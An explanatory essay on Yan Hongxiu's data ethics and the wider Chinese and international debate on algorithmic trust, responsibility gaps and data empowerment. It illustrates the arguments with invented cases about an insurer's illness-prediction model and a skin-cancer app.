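# Yan Hongxiu's data ethics: moral responsibility and trust in the data age

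## Who is Yan Hongxiu, and what is data ethics?

Yan Hongxiu (闫宏秀, born 1974) is a Chinese philosopher who works on the philosophy of technology and data ethics (数据伦理). She comes from Pingyao in Shanxi province and is a professor in the School of Marxism at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where she supervises doctoral students. Data ethics is the study of the moral problems that arise from data, the algorithms that process it and the practices around both.

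Philosophy of technology in China grew out of the dialectics of nature (自然辩证法), the branch of Marxist philosophy, going back to Friedrich Engels, that deals with nature, science and technology. This history helps explain why a philosopher of technology would work in a School of Marxism. Liu, in *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, divides the field's seventy years into five stages. In the first, a prehistory, work stayed close to practical experience. Scholars then translated foreign theory, set up their own departments and schools, and exchanged ideas with philosophers abroad. They are now trying to build a philosophy of technology with its own Chinese character. Philosophers in this field ask how tools change what people can do and what they value, and the same questions apply to data.

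Yan's writing on artificial intelligence has dealt with trust. In 2019 she published a five-page article in the journal *Theoretical Exploration* (理论探索), 《可信任：人工智能伦理未来图景的一种有效描绘》 (roughly, "Trustworthiness: An Effective Picture of the Future of AI Ethics"). She returned to the subject in December 2024 with Song Shengnan, a doctoral researcher at the same university. In *On the Essential Issue of Algorithmic Trust*, Song and Yan (2024) describe people's trust in algorithms as a product of two older kinds of trust, their trust in technology and their trust in each other. Song is the first and corresponding author, so the argument is not Yan's alone.

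Song and Yan draw on an unusually wide range of work in the 2024 article. They cite David Hume, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama on trust among people, and engineers on trusted computing and "zero trust" networks, which check every request instead of presuming that anyone already inside is safe. Engineers use "trust" for something they can build and test, while Hume and Luhmann were writing about what people expect of one another. Anyone who draws on both has to explain how the two meanings fit together.

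### What data ethics covers

The usual definition of data ethics comes from *What Is Data Ethics?*, a 2016 article by Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, two philosophers of information. They described a branch of ethics that studies moral problems about data, algorithms and the corresponding practices, and seeks morally good solutions. They divide the field into three parts. The ethics of data covers how people collect, store, share and use data. The ethics of algorithms covers software that sorts, predicts or decides, including machine learning. The ethics of practices covers the duties of the people and organisations that do this work.

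Gaps in a data set are a problem for data ethics. Suppose a city council studies loneliness by analysing posts on social media. It will learn little about elderly residents who never post, and their experience will not shape its idea of loneliness. In *Hermeneutical Injustice in Contemporary Social Science Research*, Bai and Guo argue that such gaps cause what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice. Social science supplies many of the concepts with which a society understands itself, so people missing from the data also lose some of the means to make their own experience understood. Bai and Guo ask researchers to admit the limits of big data openly and to look for other sources of knowledge. The second request matters more, because admitting that elderly residents are missing from the data does not tell the council anything about them.

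The ethics of algorithms covers cases such as a bank that trains a loan-scoring model on its own past decisions. If its managers used to reject applicants from one district, the model will probably learn to do the same, and the staff may be unable to explain any single refusal. Xu, in *Before Ethical Thoughts*, lists three such defects in machine learning: dependence on data, bias, and the "black box" that hides how a system reached its result. Xu considers these inherent technical defects and thinks that critics who treat them as moral failings expect too much of the technology. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a more caring engineer would have removed every error. It is a weaker defense of the bank, because the managers chose to let the model decide on loans, and others can judge that choice morally wherever the defect came from.

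That choice belongs to the ethics of practices, which is also the main concern of Vallor's (2023) *An Introduction to Data Ethics*, a teaching module with case studies. Vallor goes from the harms and benefits of data to the obligations that data practitioners owe the public, and then to best practices and professional codes. For example, an analyst at a retailer might find that customer records have leaked and have a manager who would rather keep quiet. The analyst can have a duty to speak up even if nothing is wrong with the retailer's algorithms.

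Floridi and Taddeo meant the parts of their division to be connected, and the loan model shows why. It involves a skewed record, an opaque program and a decision to rely on both, so someone who looks at only one of these will miss part of the wrong.

### How it differs from privacy law

Privacy law is narrower than data ethics. China's Civil Code defines privacy as the peace of a person's private life, together with the private spaces, activities and information they do not want others to know. Under that definition, a lawyer can ask whether a company intruded or whether it had consent. But the elderly residents in the loneliness example still have a complaint even if the council read public posts lawfully, as do the rejected borrowers even if every applicant signed the bank's consent form.

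Data about one person can reveal something about others, which changes what consent involves. A woman who sends a saliva sample to a DNA-testing company also discloses facts about her brothers and her children, who did not consent. *大数据时代下新的个人决定与知情同意* ("New Personal Decisions and Informed Consent in the Age of Big Data") argues that big data ties people together so closely that personal decisions and informed consent now affect other people as well, whereas they used to concern mainly the person who made them. On this view, they become a new kind of moral responsibility.

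Individuals may not be able to carry this responsibility. Hardly anyone can trace whom a click on "I agree" will affect, and it is hard to blame people for effects they could not foresee. This objection does not refute the observation about consent, but it suggests that some of the responsibility should pass to the companies and public bodies that can see the connections.

Data ethics also needs law. Peng (2026), in *On the Legal Governance of Digital Ethics*, argues that digital law loses its legitimacy if it neglects basic ethics, and that digital ethics is not put into practice unless legal institutions back it. Peng, a law professor at Yan's university, wants legislators to make the pursuit of good one of the law's stated purposes. He also wants developers and users of algorithms to disclose and explain the algorithms and their possible effects on people's rights and interests. He too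 uses the language of trust, calling technical means that meet this demand trustworthy (可信).

### Five terms the debate relies on

Floridi introduced the term "distributed morality" for good or bad outcomes that many morally neutral, or nearly neutral, actions produce together. For example, thousands of drivers might follow a navigation app down the same quiet street to save two minutes. No driver does anything wrong, but within a month the street is noisy and children can no longer cross it safely. Ethics has traditionally started from a person and an intention, but none of these drivers has a bad intention. The paper on consent differs in giving each individual a new duty, while Floridi's term describes harm that may remain even when everyone has behaved acceptably.

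A responsibility gap arises when harm occurs and no person or organization can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the idea in 2004, thinking of machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, so that their makers can no longer predict what they will do. For example, a benefits office might stop a family's payments because a computer has wrongly flagged them as likely fraudsters. The clerk followed the rules, the software firm delivered what the office ordered, and nobody could have foreseen the mistake. Wang and Liu, in *How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, name two conditions that produce such a gap: the system is not a moral agent and cannot bear blame, and the chain of responsibility among the humans is fragmented.

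Distributed morality and the responsibility gap are distinct, and either can occur without the other. If the navigation company knew what its route was doing to the street and left it in place, the harm is distributed, but there is still somebody to hold responsible. In the benefits case, a single automated decision may be enough to leave a gap. People can also dispute whether a given gap is real. The family might reasonably say that the office took on responsibility for mistakes when it bought the software, whether or not anyone could foresee them.

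Reliance means counting on a person or thing to perform as expected, without expecting goodwill or commitment. Trusting someone also means accepting vulnerability to them in the expectation that they will do what they should. A traveller with an early train relies on an alarm clock but trusts a friend who has promised to ring. The traveller is annoyed if the clock fails, but may feel let down if the friend forgets, and the friend owes an apology. The philosopher Annette Baier made this difference central to the modern discussion of trust in the 1980s. Teng (2021) opens a dissertation on trust and trustworthiness in digital ethics with Baier's remark that people notice trust as they notice air, when it runs short or turns foul.

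A chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020) follows the Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup in arguing that people need trust because their bodies make them vulnerable and dependent on one another for survival. An alarm clock is not vulnerable or dependent in this way, and on most views neither is a computer program. This is one reason philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense. Wang and Liu hold that what people call trust in AI is essentially functional reliance, an expectation about how the system will perform. They add that this reliance easily becomes a false sense of security when users cannot see how the system works and project feelings onto it.

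Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in the trusted party that make trust well founded. People can misjudge these qualities and trust a swindler or distrust an honest accountant. For this reason, Hasselbalch and Søe want the debate about AI to move from trust to trustworthiness, which would shift attention from users' feelings to developers, companies and their business models. Hasselbalch sat on the European Commission's expert group that published guidelines on trustworthy AI in 2019, the same year Yan made trustworthiness the theme of her article.

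### Yan among Chinese writers on data ethics

Chinese research on these questions comes from many disciplines. Zhang, Li and Pei (2025), in *Multidisciplinary Intersection and Multi-Scenario Embedding*, reviewed Chinese and international work on data ethics and found that disciplines were drawing closer together and that ethical governance was being applied in many digital settings. They also found that the research was not systematic enough and had too little normative content, meaning argument about what people ought to do. They ask for closer links between empirical and normative studies, and for a move from single applications to the wider system of data governance. Yan's work with Song is on the conceptual side of this literature, since it aims to explain what algorithmic trust is and what it consists of. It would benefit from the closer links to empirical studies that the reviewers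 ask for, particularly evidence about how people behave when an algorithm advises them.

Much of the argument among the philosophers has been about dataism (数据主义), the view that data is the supreme value. The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularized the word in *Homo Deus*, where he described a creed that judges everything by its contribution to data processing. In 2019 Li Lun and Huang Guan contrasted dataism with a human-centred data ethics (人本主义数据伦理). The two views differ even on simple cases, such as a patient who refuses to share medical records. A consistent dataist would see the patient as obstructing the flow of data. On a human-centred view, the records matter because of what they can do for patients, and the patient's refusal is a reason not to share them even when sharing would improve the data set.

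Other writers take this criticism further. Duan (2022), in *Ethical Calibration for an Intelligent Analysis Society*, observes that a society run on the analysis of human behaviour arrived quietly, before anyone had thoroughly examined the values behind dataism. Wen and Wang (2025), in *Analysis and Resolution of “Data Domination” from the Perspective of Modernity*, are more critical. They use "data domination" (数据宰制) for a condition in which people depend on data technology until it arranges and defines them, and they may lose their autonomy. They blame the technical rationality of modern life and see the result as a power that society no longer controls. They propose combining data technology with humanism and setting institutional limits on the power of data.

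Yan shares the human-centred aim: Song and Yan want their analysis to help protect human interests and well-being, and like Wen and Wang they look to stronger legal regulation. But their starting point is milder. Wen and Wang begin with people ruled by a technology, and treat dependence on data as itself the danger. Song and Yan present algorithmic trust as having adapted to the needs of a digital society, and say flawed applications have put it in crisis. On this view, people may depend on algorithms safely if their trust rests on good grounds.

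## Who is responsible when data shapes decisions and gives new powers?

People have better grounds for trusting an algorithm if somebody will answer for its mistakes. Song and Yan treat algorithmic trust as partly trust in people, so when an algorithm harms someone, we can reasonably ask which people are responsible. Other writers have proposed detailed ways to answer that question, and Yan's view of trust offers one way to judge between them.

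### Why intention and control do not settle it

Philosophers have usually held people responsible for an act if they controlled it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A driver who runs a red light while reading a message meets both conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), such accounts tend to focus on a person whose action has clear and direct consequences. Technology complicates this because it affects which decisions people make and how.

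A data-driven decision is one that a data-analysis system makes or largely shapes. For example, before opening an insurance applicant's file, a clerk may see that a model has flagged the applicant as suspicious. The clerk still decides whether to reject the applicant, but may not know the reason for the flag.

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain, a taxi app and a maker of fitness trackers lawfully share their customers' data. A software company uses the data to build a model that predicts serious illness, and a health insurer screens 100,000 applicants with it. The insurer rejects 1,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are healthy people who look after a sick relative. They buy the medicines, travel to the hospital every week and have stopped going for runs. Every record about them is accurate, but together the records make them look ill.

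The insurer could truthfully report that it wrongly rejected only one applicant in 500. But one in five of its rejections was a mistake, and that is the figure that matters to someone who has been rejected. The mistakes also fell entirely on carers. If 2,000 carers applied, the insurer wrongly rejected one in ten of them.

This is a case of distributed morality, since five companies took part and no one at any of them intended to reject healthy carers. Reinhart points out in *The many-hands and many-causes problems* that a complicated project can also go wrong through a combination of factors that nobody anticipated. Here the trouble came from combining data on purchases, journeys and exercise.

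*Moral zombies* (2021) gives a reason not to blame the model. A morally responsible agent has to govern itself, respond to reasons and be answerable to others, and the paper argues that algorithms are not agents of this kind. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that many philosophers also think blame would mean nothing to a machine.

Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders defended a wider idea of moral agency in work that Yan cited in her 2019 article. According to *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, they count a program as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state and can adapt the rules by which it does so, and as a moral agent if its actions can also cause good or evil. An insurance model that keeps learning would probably qualify. But calling the model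 a moral agent only identifies it as a source of harm, and a carer who wants an apology or compensation still has to find a person or a company.

Luo and Li raise the status of machines further. In *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Based on Moral Regulation Mechanisms*, they describe AI as moving from a tool to a collaborator and then to a "quasi-subject" that shapes how people perceive moral questions and act on them. But the remedies they propose rely on humans to design systems around values, respond to problems throughout a system's life and share governance among several parties.

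### What each party answers for

The three data holders had their customers' consent, but some of the data was more sensitive than the rest. *The Ethics of Trading Personal Data* (2024), a paper from Fudan University's School of Philosophy, would allow trade in non-sensitive personal data, on the grounds that the risks are controllable and society gains overall. It would prohibit trade in sensitive data except in special cases. China's Personal Information Protection Law classifies both health information and records of a person's movements as sensitive, so under the paper's proposal at least the pharmacy and the taxi app would need to justify an exception.

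This distinction misses part of the problem because it applies to each kind of data separately. A falling step count reveals little until someone combines it with a list of prescriptions. The data holders should therefore also be held responsible for what they could foresee about combining the data, and they knew their customer was building a model to predict illness.

The builder is responsible for how it tested the model. If it had compared error rates across groups of applicants, it might have noticed that the model was mistaking carers for patients. Peng's demand that developers and users of algorithms explain the algorithms' possible effects applies here. A plain warning that the model can make this mistake would help a rejected carer more than publishing the code would, because the insurer could then look for such cases.

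The insurer bears the most responsibility. It chose to let the model decide, sent the letters and can reverse the rejections. It cannot easily claim it lacked control, since one employee spending half an hour per file could review all 1,000 rejections in about three months. Under Chinese law, people can also ask the insurer for an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on them, and they can refuse such a decision if a machine made it alone.

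A regulator is responsible for supervision. Xu Maoheng, Fu Yan and colleagues (2026) think that rights and responsibilities are out of balance among the parties involved with data, and they propose a mechanism for reviewing the results of data processing. This suits the insurance case, because an inspector who checked only the inputs would find lawful contracts and accurate records. But the inspector would have to check the results for each group, because the effect on carers doesn't show in the overall figure of 0.2%.

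### Floridi's network

Floridi instead proposes that every agent whose action helped cause a distributed harm should by default bear full moral responsibility for it, whatever the agent intended. He calls this faultless responsibility, and it can be overridden for good reason.

The proposal adapts three ideas from other fields. Strict liability, from law, holds a party legally responsible for harm without proof of fault. Common knowledge, from logic, is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Back propagation, from machine learning, trains a neural network by working backwards from an error in its output to adjust the connections that produced it.

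*Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* divides the analysis into steps. An investigator identifies the outcome, here the 200 wrong rejections, then identifies the network of agents that caused it, and then passes responsibility back through the network to its members. People also need to define a good outcome beforehand, so that the agents can change their behaviour to reach it. The five companies might agree, for instance, that no more than 20 of every 1,000 rejections may be wrong.

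The comparison with neural networks is inexact, because back propagation adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error, while Floridi gives every agent full responsibility. Under his rule, each of the five companies answers for all 200 rejections. If they divided the rejections equally, each would answer for 40, although nobody could say which 40.

This rule has a practical advantage, since none of the companies can call the problem somebody else's and each has a reason to fix it if it can. But it is also blunt, because the fitness company, which supplied step counts, starts out with the same responsibility as an insurer that has ignored complaints for months. Almost everything then depends on when somebody may override the default.

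The customers are a harder case because their data trained the model, so they too helped cause the result. *Personal Decision and Informed Consent in the Age of Big Data* (2017) applies to them because it treats consent as an "other-regarding" act, one that now affects other people. A runner who shares her exercise records helps train the model to associate illness with stopping running, and this affects carers she will never meet.

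Together, the two views imply that thousands of customers bear full responsibility, at least by default, for all 200 rejections. That is very hard to accept. The privacy researchers Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that the average consumer would need 201 hours a year just to read the privacy policies of the websites they visit. Even a customer who read them all would not learn what a model might later infer about carers.

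The consent argument is more plausible as a claim about what people should consider before they agree. The runner might reasonably avoid an app whose terms openly allow sales to insurers. But Floridi's default probably shouldn't apply to customers, who could not foresee the harm.

### Lu's three levels

Lu Gefei, a researcher in civil and commercial law, is more concerned with how far a company's responsibility extends. *The Legitimate Basis and Content System of Social Responsibility of Data Processors* (Lu, 2025) divides corporate social responsibility into four questions: who is responsible, to whom, for what and to what extent. She finds that existing law is weak on the last two. Guidelines from June 2024 list seventeen social responsibilities for China's centrally owned state enterprises, but Lu considers them too general to solve the new problems that data processors face.

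Lu limits the content of the responsibility to legal and moral duties and divides its extent into three levels. A processor must do some things regardless (必须而为), should do others as fully as it can (能为尽为), and does the rest in proportion to its means (量力而为).

In the insurance case, the law requires the insurer to explain its automated decisions. Checking the model for errors about particular groups might belong to the middle level, since the insurer has the records and staff to do it. The duty to pay for an independent advice service for rejected applicants might depend on the insurer's means, so a large insurer would owe more than a small one.

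Unlike Floridi's default, Lu's scheme can distinguish between companies. Its weakness is that companies know far more about their own abilities than anyone else does. An insurer that would rather not review 1,000 files can say it lacks the capacity, so someone outside the company has to be able to check. The scheme also covers only data processors, which Chinese law defines as parties that decide for themselves why and how to handle personal information. A builder that merely followed the insurer's instructions might therefore fall outside it.

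Yan's account of trust fits Lu's approach somewhat better than Floridi's. If trusting an algorithm involves trusting people, the person who trusts it needs to know whom to turn to and what to expect from them. They can learn this from a list of duties for a named company, but not from a network of thousands of equally responsible agents. Song and Yan also look to stronger legal regulation, the starting point of Lu's scheme. But Floridi's rule is more useful for finding contributors whom a list of duties has left out.

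### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

An obvious objection to sharing responsibility widely is that each party will wait for another to act. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019) raises a version of this objection against the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who wanted to locate responsibility among the humans involved with a machine. The paper accepts that this may be right in ideal conditions. But automated cars come from complex networks of developers, often without a clear hierarchy. It is hard to establish in advance who is in command, and if the key people do not belong to one large organisation, it is unclear how to distribute responsibility among them.

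The insurance case is easier than this in one respect, because contracts connect the companies and the insurer is at the end of the chain. Even so, the five of them could easily spend a year referring a carer's complaint to one another.

One reply is that people can choose to take on the responsibility. The philosopher John Danaher calls this "responsibilisation" and had in mind tragic choices, in which every option carries a moral cost. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) extends the idea to cases such as a radiologist who defers to an opaque system and cannot resolve doubts about its result. The radiologist accepts responsibility while acknowledging the gap. This attitude is admirable in a doctor but a poor basis for dealing with companies, because they have a financial reason not to volunteer.

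*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) offers a better reply. It points out that people hold each other accountable in several ways, including criminal penalties, compensation, damage to careers and public disapproval. There is no reason to distribute these all in the same way. A political system could make the designer of a weapon compensate victims while the commander who used it loses a promotion. The question then becomes which kind of accountability each party should face, rather than whether it is responsible.

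In the carers' case, this could mean the insurer reconsiders all 200 applications and pays compensation. The builder would repair the model at its own expense, and the manager who ignored the first complaints would lose a bonus. The data holders might face public criticism and tighter limits on future sales. The carers would not have to prove which company caused what share of the harm.

Joint and several liability already helps victims get compensation. A victim can claim the full amount from any one of several liable parties, who then divide it among themselves. China's Personal Information Protection Law applies this to processors that jointly decide how to handle personal information and cause damage by infringing people's rights. This resembles Floridi's rule that each agent is fully responsible, except that a court can enforce it. The three data holders might escape liability because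 they shared data without jointly deciding how the insurer would use it.

Both tools need a public body that can assign and enforce the penalties. So the objection holds when people merely declare that responsibility is shared, but it is much weaker when an institution has divided that responsibility among them.

### Whom data empowers

Data empowerment (数据赋能) is the added ability that people, companies and governments gain by collecting and using data. Local government is a common example in China. *Full Element Clarity* examines an urban management platform in Gusu, a district of Suzhou, and finds that it markedly strengthened the local government's capacity to gather data, notice what it shows and understand it. Vague problems became clear, as did the available resources and the results of the government's work.

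This helps a district that wants to solve its residents' problems quickly, but it does not necessarily let residents see more clearly what the government is doing. Empowerment can improve services for everyone and still widen the gap between the people who hold the data and the people it describes.

In *认真对待个人信息保护的社会结构* ("Taking the Social Structure of Personal Information Protection Seriously"), the legal scholar Yang Jian (2022) objects to this kind of change in power. He rejects the argument that AI's reshaping of social life is acceptable because the results are good. He thinks the argument gets the facts wrong and cannot be justified in terms of values. He argues that AI creates a hidden and improper asymmetry, which changes who has power over whom and weakens the legitimacy of coercion. Technology companies and the government therefore have a duty to win back the public's trust. On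 this view, even an insurer with a perfect model would have to explain to applicants the power it holds over them.

In a study of the digital divide, Xu Qian (2022) argues that older people's disadvantage will not disappear as technology improves and generations change. Resources may become even more unequally distributed as more of life becomes digital. She recommends strengthening older people's digital rights and abilities, targeting social support more closely, and improving public services.

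People can lose out when they are in the data as well as when they are missing from it. *Framing data inequality as an information justice lens* (Jia, Yan and Du, 2026) examines inequality in access, representation and control, using interviews with 36 people who help design algorithms in China, work with them or use them in daily life. (This Yan is Hui Yan, not Yan Hongxiu.) The system holds plenty of data about the carers in the insurance case, but they are not accurately represented and have no control over how companies interpret the data.

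This makes privacy harder to protect through consent. Xu Tianxi (2024) argues that China's system of notice and consent has not resolved the conflicts of interest between the people the data describes and the companies that control it, or among the companies themselves. He wants the law to consider fair distribution of the gains as well as security and efficiency. Sharing the profits would be fairer to customers, but it would not help a carer who has lost her insurance, though she was not ill and never told anyone she was. Protecting her would require limits on what an insurer may infer from the data and how it may use the inference, as well as rules about who may collect the data.

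Wen and Wang would see a larger problem in her situation. They trace data domination to reason developing and then becoming alienated from itself, and they call dataism a rebellion against the ideals of modernity. They want technology to serve people's free and all-round development, a phrase from Marx.

The insurance case could easily turn into domination of this kind. Once carers learn how the model works, they may leave their phones at home on hospital days or ask a neighbour to collect the prescriptions. Even if the insurer never wrongly rejected anyone again, carers would be arranging their lives around the model's mistakes, a harm that counting wrong rejections would miss.

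Wen and Wang, however, describe data domination as the inevitable result of modern technical rationality. If it were inevitable, it would be hard to blame the insurer for its part in it, or to see how the institutional limits they recommend could work. Their argument is stronger if technical rationality only makes domination likely, because legislators and companies can then still prevent it and are responsible if they do not try.

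## Can people trust data and the AI built on it?

Carers who leave their phones at home to hide their hospital visits from an insurer have stopped trusting the companies that collect their data. If enough carers do this, the data will become less complete, and the next model will be trained on fewer records that show how carers differ from patients. Carers will then have even less reason to trust it.

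Song and Yan call trust the cornerstone of human civilization and see distrust as a threat to society as a whole. They think the crisis in algorithmic trust affects the orderly running of public and private life, which helps explain why Yan makes trust so central to the ethics of AI. People get no benefit from a fair and accurate program if they refuse to use it, and trusting a bad program increases the harm it does.

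### What people trust in an algorithm

Suppose a hospital offers an app that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer. A woman photographs a mole, the app classifies it as harmless, and she cancels her dermatologist appointment. She is trusting the data, which consists of thousands of older photographs that doctors labelled as cancerous or harmless. She is also trusting the algorithm that learned from them, the company that built the app and the hospital that recommended it.

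Song and Yan's account can cover all four, because they regard algorithmic trust as a fusion of trust in technology and trust between people. The two are hard to separate here because the woman cannot test the app herself, so her confidence in the technology depends on her confidence in the doctors who labelled the photographs and the staff who tested the result.

She may still have good reason to trust one party and not another. The app could be excellent at recognising cancer while the company sells its users' photographs to advertisers, so she could reasonably believe the app's results and still refuse to send it a picture. Asking whom she trusts to do what is therefore more useful than asking whether she trusts AI.

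Song and Yan cite the political scientist Russell Hardin on what makes trust well founded. Hardin argued that we have reason to trust someone who has their own reason to take our interests seriously, usually because they want the relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest. A hospital that hopes to treat the woman for the next thirty years has more reason to take her interests seriously than a company whose owners plan to sell it in the spring. Song and Yan also cite *Cooperation without Trust?*, in which Karen Cook, Hardin and Margaret Levi argue that institutions often let people cooperate when they have little reason to trust each other. Hardin's interest in institutions fits Song and Yan's call for stronger legal regulation, though citing him does not commit them to his theory.

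### How data builds or damages trust

Trouble with the mole app can begin when the hospital collects the photographs. Patients may have let doctors photograph them for treatment and later learn that a company used the pictures to build a product. They would lose trust in the hospital even if the app worked perfectly. If nearly all the pictures show light skin and the app therefore misses cancers on dark skin, patients would lose trust in the app, even with everyone's consent. The company could improve the app with more photographs of dark skin, but it would have to ask the same people the app had just failed to provide them.

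Organisations that want to share data could use a data trust, which is modelled on the legal arrangement in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. (Chinese has separate words for the legal arrangement, 信托, and for trust in the ordinary sense, 信任.) Xu Huageng (2026), in *面向人工智能的数据信托体系构建* ("Building a Data Trust System for Artificial Intelligence"), describes an independent third party that controls and manages data so that others can share it. This trustee would have to fulfil the duties of trust law and comply with data regulations. Xu thinks this would let data circulate in a trustworthy way, which is especially important for trustworthy AI.

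Under this arrangement, the woman would have to trust the trustee to decide who may use her photograph. That is an improvement if the trustee earns nothing from selling photographs or apps. But legal scholar Huang Weiwen notes in *算法信任的法律性质* ("The Legal Nature of Algorithmic Trust", 2025) that data trusts remain mostly theoretical and that their supporters disagree widely about who should be the trustee.

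Trust also depends on what an organisation later does with the data. A patient who shares a photograph with a hospital to improve cancer screening may feel betrayed if it reaches her employer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum would say that the hospital has broken the norms of the setting in which the patient shared the photograph. One such breach can make patients reluctant to share anything, including the photographs that would improve the app.

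### Does trust need goodwill?

Annette Baier thought that people who trust someone depend on that person's goodwill. She gave the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. They were only relying on him, even though he was a person. On Baier's view, the mole app can't betray anyone either, because it has no goodwill.

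Taddeo and Floridi defended the broader idea of e-trust, trust that arises in digital settings. Sceptics had doubted that people could trust each other online, where they rarely meet and may share few norms. In a 2010 paper that Song and Yan cite, Taddeo modelled trust between artificial agents, such as two programs that trade with each other. The buying program checks how often the selling program has succeeded and does not consider goodwill. If the seller delivered on time in 96 of its last 100 orders and the buyer's threshold is 90, the buyer hands over the task and saves the effort of supervising it.

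Wang and Liu consider e-trust a new name for ordinary reliance, since electronic systems have no goodwill. They agree with the philosopher Charles Ess, who thinks AI lacks the emotions, moral will and body that trust requires. Ess warns that people who mistake reliance for trust may expect too much of a machine and overlook the humans who are responsible for it.

Song and Yan cite Taddeo but not Baier. They could still accept that the technological side of algorithmic trust is reliance, since the other side concerns people, who can show goodwill or fail to. This would require little change to their account, though it would mean that, strictly speaking, nobody trusts the mole app itself.

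He Li (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Serve as Trustee?*, would not concede so much. He Li thinks that critics of "trustworthy AI" judge it one-sidedly because they start from trust between people and from the person who trusts, and that its defenders have failed because they start from the same place. He Li looks instead at the qualities that make AI worthy of trust, which suits the emphasis on trustworthiness in Yan's 2019 article. This approach works well for qualities that engineers can test, such as accuracy. But if trust also requires goodwill, the critics can repeat their objection.

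Some of this disagreement may come from looking for a single answer. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, points out that an adequate theory has to cover many forms of both trust and AI. A passenger on a self-driving bus mainly wants to arrive safely, while someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may expect something closer to friendship. The passenger's attitude is much easier to describe as reliance than the chatbot user's.

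### When reliance becomes false security

Wang and Liu insist on the distinction because reliance can give users a false sense of security. A good record can make this worse, because users mistake familiarity for understanding. They watch less carefully and may be unable to take over quickly in an unusual case.

A more accurate app can leave more patients with wrong results if the person checking it becomes less careful. Suppose a nurse checks the mole app's results, and the app makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 photographs. If she catches 90 percent of them, 10 patients receive a wrong result. A new version makes only 50 mistakes, but the nurse has come to trust it and now catches just half of them, so 25 patients receive a wrong result.

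Feelings can have a similar effect. Wang and Liu cite experiments by Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon, who found that people unthinkingly apply social rules such as politeness and reciprocity to computers. Designers can exploit this by giving an app a warm voice and sympathetic replies. The woman with the mole may then feel that the app cares about her, which makes its result harder for her to doubt.

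This seriously challenges Song and Yan, because "a fusion of trust in technology and trust between people" could also describe her mistake. She has taken an attitude that suits a doctor and applied it to a program. They can answer that the interpersonal side of algorithmic trust should be trust in actual people, such as the doctors and engineers behind the app. But users also need help distinguishing those people from the app's friendly manner, and a company with a friendly app has little reason to provide it.

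### Meaningful human control

Wang and Liu propose meaningful human control as a remedy. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed this idea in the debate about autonomous weapons. It sets two conditions, neither of which requires anyone to steer the system from moment to moment. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people in each situation. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands both the technology and its moral significance.

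To meet the tracking condition, designers would specify where a system should operate as well as where it can. The mole app's makers, for instance, could decide that only a doctor should assess a photograph of a child, even if the app can. A clear limit like this also lets users know how far to trust the app. In medicine, Wang and Liu want systems to show how uncertain each result is, which patients it suits and where the training data falls short.

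Tracing depends on matching responsibility to authority and ability. People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A nurse who has to approve 600 results in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. The hospital has given her authority without the ability to use it properly, so it would be unfair to blame her for a missed cancer.

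Wang and Liu also call for records of who chose the training data and decision thresholds, and of which version of a model produced each result. An investigator could use these records to find out who made the important decisions, even without a complete explanation of the model's internal reasoning. Wang and Liu do not demand such an explanation, which may be impossible to give for a deep-learning system.

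Wang and Liu think that when these conditions are met, trust in AI becomes more than reliance. It becomes a normative relation, one that involves what people ought to do. This is a convincing description of the woman's relation to the hospital, but less so of her relation to the app, which has no more goodwill than before. Identifiable people have now undertaken to keep the app within limits, and she can trust them to do it.

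Like Song and Yan, Wang and Liu make trust in AI depend on people, but they have the advantage of offering conditions a hospital could check. Their remedy need not conflict with Taddeo's point that trust saves the effort of supervision, because the patients who trust the app are not the people who supervise it.

### Trust between provider and user

Huang treats trust in algorithms as a relation between an algorithm's provider and its user. The user hands over a task to reach a goal, and the provider responds by showing it is able and willing to pursue that goal.

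Huang rejects the view that algorithmic trust is just a feeling, because a company could produce the feeling by deceiving users or deleting bad reviews, and the law should not protect a feeling produced that way. He also denies that good results are enough for trust, since people may distrust self-driving cars even when the cars are much safer than human drivers. This example is weak because those people may be misjudging the risk. His stronger argument is that trust also depends on an algorithm's aims. A travel site might show the cheapest flight 95 percent of the time and save the other 5 percent for airlines that pay it a commission. Its average results would look good, but travellers would have reason to distrust it.

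Other scholars equate algorithmic trust with trust in the rules that govern algorithms. Huang replies that this confuses what trust needs with what it consists of. Life needs sunlight, air and water, but it consists of substances such as proteins and nucleic acids. Similarly, trust may need regulation but not consist of it. Song and Yan can accept this, since they want to know what algorithmic trust consists of and expect the answer to help strengthen the law.

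Huang identifies the elements of algorithmic trust as the algorithm's ability, its intention and the user's knowledge of both. Intention is the most controversial, because it is unclear whether a program can have one. Huang answers that algorithms have derived intentions, which show in their automated decisions. But he concedes that with present technology people are trusting a combined system of humans and machines, and that the law need not treat an algorithm as a person. If the mole app's intentions derive from its makers, a patient who wants to know what the app is for has to ask what the makers want from it. This supports Song and Yan's view that trust in an algorithm is partly trust in people.

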